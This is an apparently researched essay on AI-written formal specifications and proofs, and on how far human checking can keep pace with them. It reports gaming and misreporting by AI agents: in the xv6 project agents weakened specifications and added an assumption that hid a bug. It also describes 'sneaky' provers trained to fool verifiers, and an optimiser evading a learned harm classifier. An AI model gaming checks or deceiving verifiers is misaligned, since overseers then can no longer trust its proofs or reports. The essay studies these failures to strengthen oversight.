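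The word "harm" is the only hard part of writing "the probability that the robot harms somebody this year is below one in a million" in logic. One solution is to write the rest of the formula in logic and train a neural network to recognise harm. *Agents as Software* (2026) discusses a similar approach for AI agents, in which some terms in a logical rule are written in ordinary language or combine neural networks with logic. A specification that relies on a network this way is only partly explicit, because people can read the formula but not the network's criteria for harm.

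A learned specification is vulnerable to *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a network learns to recognise harm from hospital records. It may ordinarily work well, because people who get badly hurt usually go to hospital. But an AI searching for plans that the network classifies as harmless might find one that stops ambulances from reaching injured people. The proof that this plan meets the specification would be valid, even though the plan is harmful. The network therefore has to be more accurate as the AI gets better at searching.

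Sometimes a specification can avoid defining a difficult word by stating what the whole system must do. Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but a specification can require that the car never touch one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for self-driving cars. It is much less useful for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases.

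### How well do language models write specifications?

In 2025, language models were much better at writing specifications than at proving that programs met them. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave models 189 programming tasks in Lean. It scored each specification by trying to prove it equivalent to one that people had written or checked, and used test cases when that was inconclusive.

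One task was to remove the item at position k from a list of n items, counting from zero. The specification should require k < n. With five items, "k < n − 1" wrongly forbids removing the last item, at position 4, and "k < n + 1" wrongly allows position 5, which doesn't exist. OpenAI's o3, the best general model, wrote correct programs for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but found proofs for 4.9%.

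*CLEVER* (2025) set a stricter test with 161 tasks. The AI had to write a specification and prove in Lean that it was equivalent to a hidden one written by people. It then had to write a program and prove that the program met the hidden specification. The best AI in the original study completed one task from start to finish.

Specifications can look worse than they are because proofs are difficult. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked specifications against about 750 right answers and ten wrong ones per task instead of using equivalence proofs. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of six models from 2025 or earlier, passed on 28% of 164 tasks. A specification could pass only if an AI prover proved that it accepted every right answer, and the same prover managed this for only 30% of the specifications that experts had written. The 28%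 therefore reflects the limits of both the prover and the specifications. Many of Gemini's other failures were invalid code.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, returned to the CLEVER tasks with coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents could also report that a task was impossible and argue why. The researchers found that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. In 13 more tasks, the description had a reasonable reading that differed from the official one.

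The table compares the best results on each part of the test:

| | Original study, 2025 | Best agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's specification proved equivalent to the official one | 3 of 161 | 67 of 161 |
| AI's specification judged a valid reading of the task | – | 159 of 161 |
| AI's program proved to meet the official specification | 14 of 161 | 105 of 161 |
| The same, counting only tasks with sound official specifications | – | 72 of 78 |

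The figures for specifications count a task as a success if any of up to three runs succeeded. The agents judged which readings were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected the strongest agent's work. The tasks are short and adapted from a well-known public benchmark, so they don't show how well AI would specify a power grid.

Even so, proof was no longer the main bottleneck. AI could now prove that a small program met a sound specification about 92% of the time, and it could usually write a defensible specification too. Most of the gap between 159 and 67 came from errors in the official specifications and from differing readings of the English. Claude wrote 290 alternative specifications for 105 of the tasks to cover every reasonable reading, and only 15 of them matched the official ones.

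### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Most of the errors in the official CLEVER specifications were mistakes in using Lean rather than misunderstandings of the task. In 15 of them, somebody had written "A and B" instead of "if A, then B". Suppose a specification should require that if a list isn't empty, the output is its largest number. Written with "and", it also requires that the list isn't empty, so no program can meet it when the list is empty.

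Weak specifications are harder to notice than impossible ones. Claude wrote programs for 34 of the faulty specifications, with proofs accepted by Lean that the programs met them. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications, while comparing them with independently written ones exposed most of the rest. But this comparison misses a fault when both writers make the same mistake. It can also pass impossible specifications, because CLEVER's test counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either.

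Mathematics has similar cases, such as the OpenAI manuscripts whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. Lean can't detect this mismatch because it checks only the code.

Errors can also lie outside the specification, in the assumptions that connect a verified program to everything around it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate several computers, with machine-checked proofs. Code review and testing revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

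In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. According to a passage from the study quoted in Faria's (2017) mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs they did find were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", the code that connects a verified program to the operating system. The proofs therefore worked, but people who relied on the whole system could still lose data or get wrong answers.

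MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. Its example is whether a request takes effect at most once. A bank customer's payment might go through but the confirmation might get lost, so the customer's phone sends the request again. If the specification requires only that every request eventually take effect, a system that pays twice can still be proved correct.

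### Is a specification a choice or a discovery?

One reading of the bitter lesson is that AI should learn specifications, as it learns everything else. The benchmarks support this for translation. Half of CLEVER's human-written specifications contained mistakes, and the best agent made far fewer. Developers can also use more computation to train models to write specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's specifications, with a reward based on how many wrong outputs they reject. If the contents of minds are as complex as Sutton believes, a short list of hand-written rules will leave out much of what people care about.

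The opposing view is that a specification expresses a choice about acceptable risk, which computation can't discover. Two towns with identical water tanks could choose different limits on flooding because they disagree about how much flood damage would justify the cost of a better pump, without either being wrong about any fact.

A defender of learning could reply that people's preferences are facts too, so with enough data an AI could predict which limit they would choose. This is right for many everyday requests. Somebody who asks a program to remove duplicates usually has a particular result in mind, and TiCoder can identify it.

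Shared risks are different because people disagree about which ones to accept. Suppose nine of a building's ten residents would accept a flood every ten years to save money, but the tenth, who lives in the basement, would not. Learning all ten preferences perfectly would not settle whether an AI should follow the majority or protect the tenth resident. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to preferences, since someone who drives an unsafe car may be unable to afford a safer one.

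Dalrymple and colleagues also treat acceptable risk as a choice, which people should ideally make through "collective deliberation". They say only "ideally", so a company that set its own limits could still meet their definition of GS AI. One way to express the choice is a *societal risk curve*, which limits how often accidents of each size may happen. For example, a curve might allow one accident every ten years that kills one person, but only one every 100,000 years that kills a hundred people.

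This position is strongest when people can state their choice briefly. A town council can vote on how often a tank may flood, and machines can do the rest. For a general assistant, people would have to decide about millions of situations, most of which nobody has thought of. They could settle a few thousand and have a network extend the pattern to the others, but then a black box would make most of the decisions. An AI could instead write explicit rules that fit the settled cases. But many sets of rules would fit them equally well, as the edge and the obstacle did in the grid game, and people would still have to choose among them.

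AI can make that choice easier by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree, as TiCoder does for small programs. But whoever selects the cases also influences the decision. If an AI shows the residents only floods in empty basements, they may approve a limit they would reject after seeing a flood in an occupied one.

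## Does human checking become the part that does not grow with computation?

Human checking becomes the limit if the text that people must approve grows with the system. If that text stays the same size, machines can produce ever more code and proofs without giving people more to read. Accuracy is also a problem, because experiments suggest that people miss many of the mistakes in what they read.

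### The objection at the checking stage

If machines write the world models, as the reply to the bitter lesson requires, people still have to understand each model well enough to approve it. More computation would produce more models, but the same few experts would have to review them all, and they would read no faster. Human understanding would then slow the models' approval instead of their creation.

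Software developers already describe this problem. One developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. If it takes three times as long, review makes up 75% of the total time, so even generating the code instantly would make the whole job only 1.33 times as fast. In general, if human work takes up a fraction h of the total time, speeding up the rest can't make the whole job more than 1/h times as fast.

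*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds competition to the argument. In its model, computation keeps lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of human verification rises, because experts are scarce and it can take a long time to find out whether a judgement was right. Companies therefore have a growing incentive to deploy AI without verifying its work, and a company that waits for its auditors could lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The model is theoretical, but Lahiri reports that some developers already accept AI-written code with little or no review.

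### How much do people have to read?

A proof checker lets people skip reading the proof, and also the program if the proof is about one. They still have to read the theorem's statement and all its assumptions. As Ammann writes in ARIA's 2026 thesis, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". In GS AI, those assumptions include the whole world model.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) gives line counts for a real system, xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude agents to verify it in Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of renting some computers.

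Their main theorem limits what the system can print on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will print anything. The theorem holds no matter how the eight processor cores interleave their work, and it also covers power failures.

| Part | Lines | Must people read it? |
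|---|---|---|
| Code of the kernel, the core of the operating system | 6,657 | No |
| Specifications of the kernel's individual functions | 85,030 | No |
| Proofs about those functions | 445,970 | No |
| What the console may show | 1,591 | Yes |
| Models of the memory, the devices and the initial disk | 3,036 | Yes |
| Model of the processor | 21,212 | Yes, unless they trust others who have |
| All the Rocq text, including parts not listed here | 1,597,440 | Only the three parts marked "yes" |

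People don't need to read the function specifications, because the main theorem doesn't mention them. If two of them conflicted, the proofs of different parts of the kernel wouldn't fit together, and Rocq would reject the main proof.

People have to read 4,627 lines of the Rocq text (0.29%) if the processor model is left out, and 25,839 lines (1.6%) if it is included. Both shares are tiny, but the first count is 70% of the length of the kernel's own code, and the second is nearly four times its length. Verification therefore saved people little or no reading compared with the code itself, but it gave them far better assurance for their effort, since the work uncovered ten bugs in a kernel that students study and modify.

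Most of what people must read is the world model, which describes the processor, memory and devices. It is about 15 times as long as the description of what the console may show, but it can be reused. For example, the processor model comes from RISC-V International, which maintains the standard for this type of processor, and anyone who verifies other software for such processors can rely on the same text.

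We need a reading speed to convert lines into hours. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), programmers took an average of 133.5 seconds per question to judge conditions on a program's output, most of them a line or two long.

The 4,627 lines contain 630 definitions. If each definition took as long to read as one question, reading them all would take 23 hours. If each line took that long, the total would be 172 hours, or about a month of full-time work. At the per-line rate, the processor model would add 787 hours, and reading all the Rocq text would take about 59,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work. Even the per-line estimates may be too low, because a definition in an operating system is harder to understand than a condition on a short Python function.

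### When the system grows tenfold

The next table starts from the 172 hours and shows what would happen if developers verified much larger systems in the same way:

| Size of the system | Reading time if the statement grows in proportion | Reading time if the statement stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| xv6 | 172 hours | 172 hours |
| 10 times as large | 1,720 hours | 172 hours |
| 100 times as large | 17,200 hours | 172 hours |

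If the statement grows in proportion to the output, people still read only 0.29% of the text, but their reading hours grow at the same rate. Human reading then limits how fast developers can work, however much computing power they buy. Developers also have more reason to skip the check as systems grow, since skipping it saves one person a month of work on a system like xv6 and more than eight years on a system 100 times as large. If the statement stays fixed, a rival who skips the check gains a month at most.

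The statement people must read grows only if the new parts change what the system does for its users. A faster file system would make the code and proofs longer, but the console should still show the same text. Each new command, however, needs its own description, and the 1,591 lines cover only a handful of commands, such as printing text and searching a file. If the user runs most other programs, the theorem still guarantees that the kernel is protected but doesn't limit what the console may show. Developers can therefore keep a statement short by leaving out much of the system's behaviour, which gives people less to read but weakens the guarantee.

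The evidence on updating proofs is encouraging. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs 26 times to match new versions of xv6. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts. If the theorem's statement doesn't change, people don't have to read it again. This partly answers the worry that a guarantee can't keep up with a changing system, but it doesn't help when the world changes and the world model has to change too.

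Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* comes close to the ideal of a fixed statement. AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were faithful. Because every translation has to preserve meaning, people could define correctness once for the whole class of tasks. They spent about two working days on the project, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. However, few jobs have a goal this uniform.

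A physical system is probably closer to the proportional case. A power grid with ten times as many substations can reuse one description of how a transformer works, but somebody still has to confirm that each site has the equipment the model lists. Sensors and automatic tests can do some of that work. Checking the equipment is also different from reading the model, because even a perfectly clear model can list a transformer that isn't there.

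### How many mistakes do people find?

The 133.5 seconds come from an experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Kaufman and colleagues showed them short functions, each with a description and an assertion, which is a condition that the function's output must meet. Language models had written the assertions. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was right, assuming that the function was correct.

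The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. For example, one function returns the numbers that two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion kept repeats from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

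These rates make human approval weak evidence. Suppose one specification in ten is faulty. Reviewers like these would approve

0.9 × 0.739 + 0.1 × 0.510 ≈ 71.6%

of all specifications, and 0.051/0.716, or about 7%, of the approved ones would be faulty. One person's approval would reduce the risk only from 10% to 7%. Adding reviewers would help less than one might hope, because people tend to miss the same faults. A majority vote would almost certainly have approved the faulty assertion about shared numbers.

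There were some signs of rubber-stamping. People who wrongly accepted a faulty assertion took 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 seconds for those who caught the fault. Both groups rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI has written, or that finding a fault may take more thought than confirming a correct statement. But the programmers also rejected about a quarter of the correct assertions, so they weren't accepting everything.

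Plain English explanations didn't help, even when they were accurate. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, 54% of judgements were right, compared with 63% with no explanation. That difference could be due to chance, but the programmers were also significantly more confident with the incomplete explanations. By contrast, TiCoder's users made far better judgements after answering its questions about specific inputs and outputs. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures aren't comparable, but examples may well help more than descriptions. When ten people thought aloud in a follow-up study, those who judged an assertion to be faulty had usually worked through a counterexample.

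The programmers were unfamiliar with the code, took about two minutes per question and received a $12 gift card. Auditors of a power grid would have more time and more at stake. But neither general programming experience nor experience writing assertions predicted who did well, so hiring experienced programmers may not be enough.

Experts can also miss a problem in a long text. Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that the work was finished. It replied that their theorem about surviving crashes was empty, because the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this earlier as one item in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. By the end, the project had 165,505 lines of such notes.

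Tests found many errors in the xv6 world model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small programs on a software emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies between the results and what their model allowed. The most serious disk discrepancy was that the model carried out requests in the order they arrived, but the emulated disk could reorder them. Tests like these don't require people to read more, although they can't cover every case.

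### Training an AI to be easy to check

People may check an AI's solutions better if the AI learns to write them so that people can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a language model only to get the right answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

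The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. A sneaky prover earns them for incorrect solutions that convince it.
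3. The prover's new solutions, including the deceptive ones, go into the verifier's next round of training, and the process repeats.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also got better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though no person had taken part in the training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's and correct much more often, but they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at 20 percentage points (60% of answers correct instead of 80%).

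This roughly measures the gap between the best artifact and the best checkable one for one training method. A better method could narrow the gap, and Kim and Lee propose one that divides the work. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer. A separate *translator* then learns to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right and the translated solutions scored 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A prover trained in roughly the original way scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small, old models, and they suspect that part of the original method's low score came from not letting the prover reason before it wrote its solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also rewrites the solver's wrong answers, 43% of the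 total, so somebody still has to catch those.

This division of labour resembles GS AI's, where a black box can find a plan as long as something else justifies it. But the verifier has to be trained on problems with known answers, as it was in both experiments, and nobody has a list of correct world models for power grids to train it on.

The difference in size between prover and verifier also mattered. The original method worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's training computation. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that different settings would have fixed this, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all. If the same is true of people, solutions may become harder for them to check as provers grow, because people's ability to check won't grow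 with the provers.

### Can people read less without trusting another AI?

ARIA is funding tools that point auditors to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann says the aim is to let a small team audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. Some ways of doing this reduce how much people have to read, while others move their trust from one AI to another.

A counterexample can let anyone see that a specification is wrong without trusting the AI that found it. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a file of small theorems that experts hadn't finished proving for an operating system. Claude reported that five of the specifications were wrong, and human experts confirmed all five. One stated that if you remove the first item of a list, no item equal to it remains. The list [3, 5, 3] shows that this is false, since removing the first 3 leaves another.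 Sometimes a machine can also confirm the fault. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build whole verified projects, uses machine-checked evidence of faults in its own tasks to correct them.

A search that finds no counterexample is much less informative. People then have to trust that the AI searched thoroughly and reported what it found. They also have to recognise a bad outcome, which is easy for a list of numbers but harder for a supply chain plan.

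*Small modules with stated interfaces* reduce reading if a theorem connects them. Because xv6 has a main theorem, people don't have to read its 85,030 lines of function specifications, which would take about 3,150 hours at the slower speed. A well-chosen rule for a whole module can also make the specification much shorter. Lahiri says that one *class invariant*, a property that always holds for a module's data, can replace hundreds of specifications of single functions.

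Somebody still has to choose the modules well, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were bad at this. The agents' specifications for the file system described raw blocks of data on the disk and became unmanageable. After the researchers made them describe files and directories instead, the agents could finish the proofs. Modules had reduced the reading, but the design still took a lot of human thought, and the two researchers typed about 160,000 words of instructions over the whole project. *Vero* points to the same weakness. Its best AI system fully solved 27 of the 43 projects, and the difficulty was organising a whole project rather than proving individual steps.

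*Sampling* means reading only part of the text. It is useful for estimating how often an AI makes mistakes, but a guarantee can fail because of a single mistake, which a small sample is likely to miss. Suppose exactly one of the 630 definitions in the xv6 statement is faulty, and auditors read a random tenth of them. There is a 90% chance that the faulty definition isn't in their sample. If they notice only half of the faults in what they read, as the Python programmers did, the chance of missing it rises to 95%. Even if they read perfectly and find no faults in their 63 definitions, they can't be 95% confident that fewer than 25 of the 630 are faulty.

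AI reviewers can read everything, but people then have to trust the reviewers. They are useful. In the xv6 project, one agent spent about two days revising a design that didn't work. The researchers gave the design to two other agents for review, and the three agents passed it back and forth about ten times in a few hours. Each round revealed problems that no agent had found alone, and the first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

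Ammann still wants people involved, because full automation would pass on the AI's mistakes or misalignment. The xv6 project shows how such mistakes could arise without bad intent. Early on, agents often changed a function's specification to make the proof easier, or weakened it until it guaranteed very little. Once, an agent missed a bug and added an assumption that hid it. Rocq can list every such assumption a theorem depends on, so people can catch them without reading the proof, but it can't detect that a definition has the wrong meaning.

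A second copy of the same AI may be a poor safeguard against such mistakes. When Kirchner and colleagues made the verifier as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool over successive rounds. They suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. AI reviewers from different developers might have fewer weaknesses in common, but they learn from much of the same text.

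People can rely less on AI reviewers by asking for evidence with every objection. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents reported a fault in a processor specification and gave examples of behaviour that the specification wrongly allowed. The researchers could judge the fault from those examples. They still read about 500 lines of AI-written definitions themselves, because when a reviewer raises no objection, there is no evidence to check.
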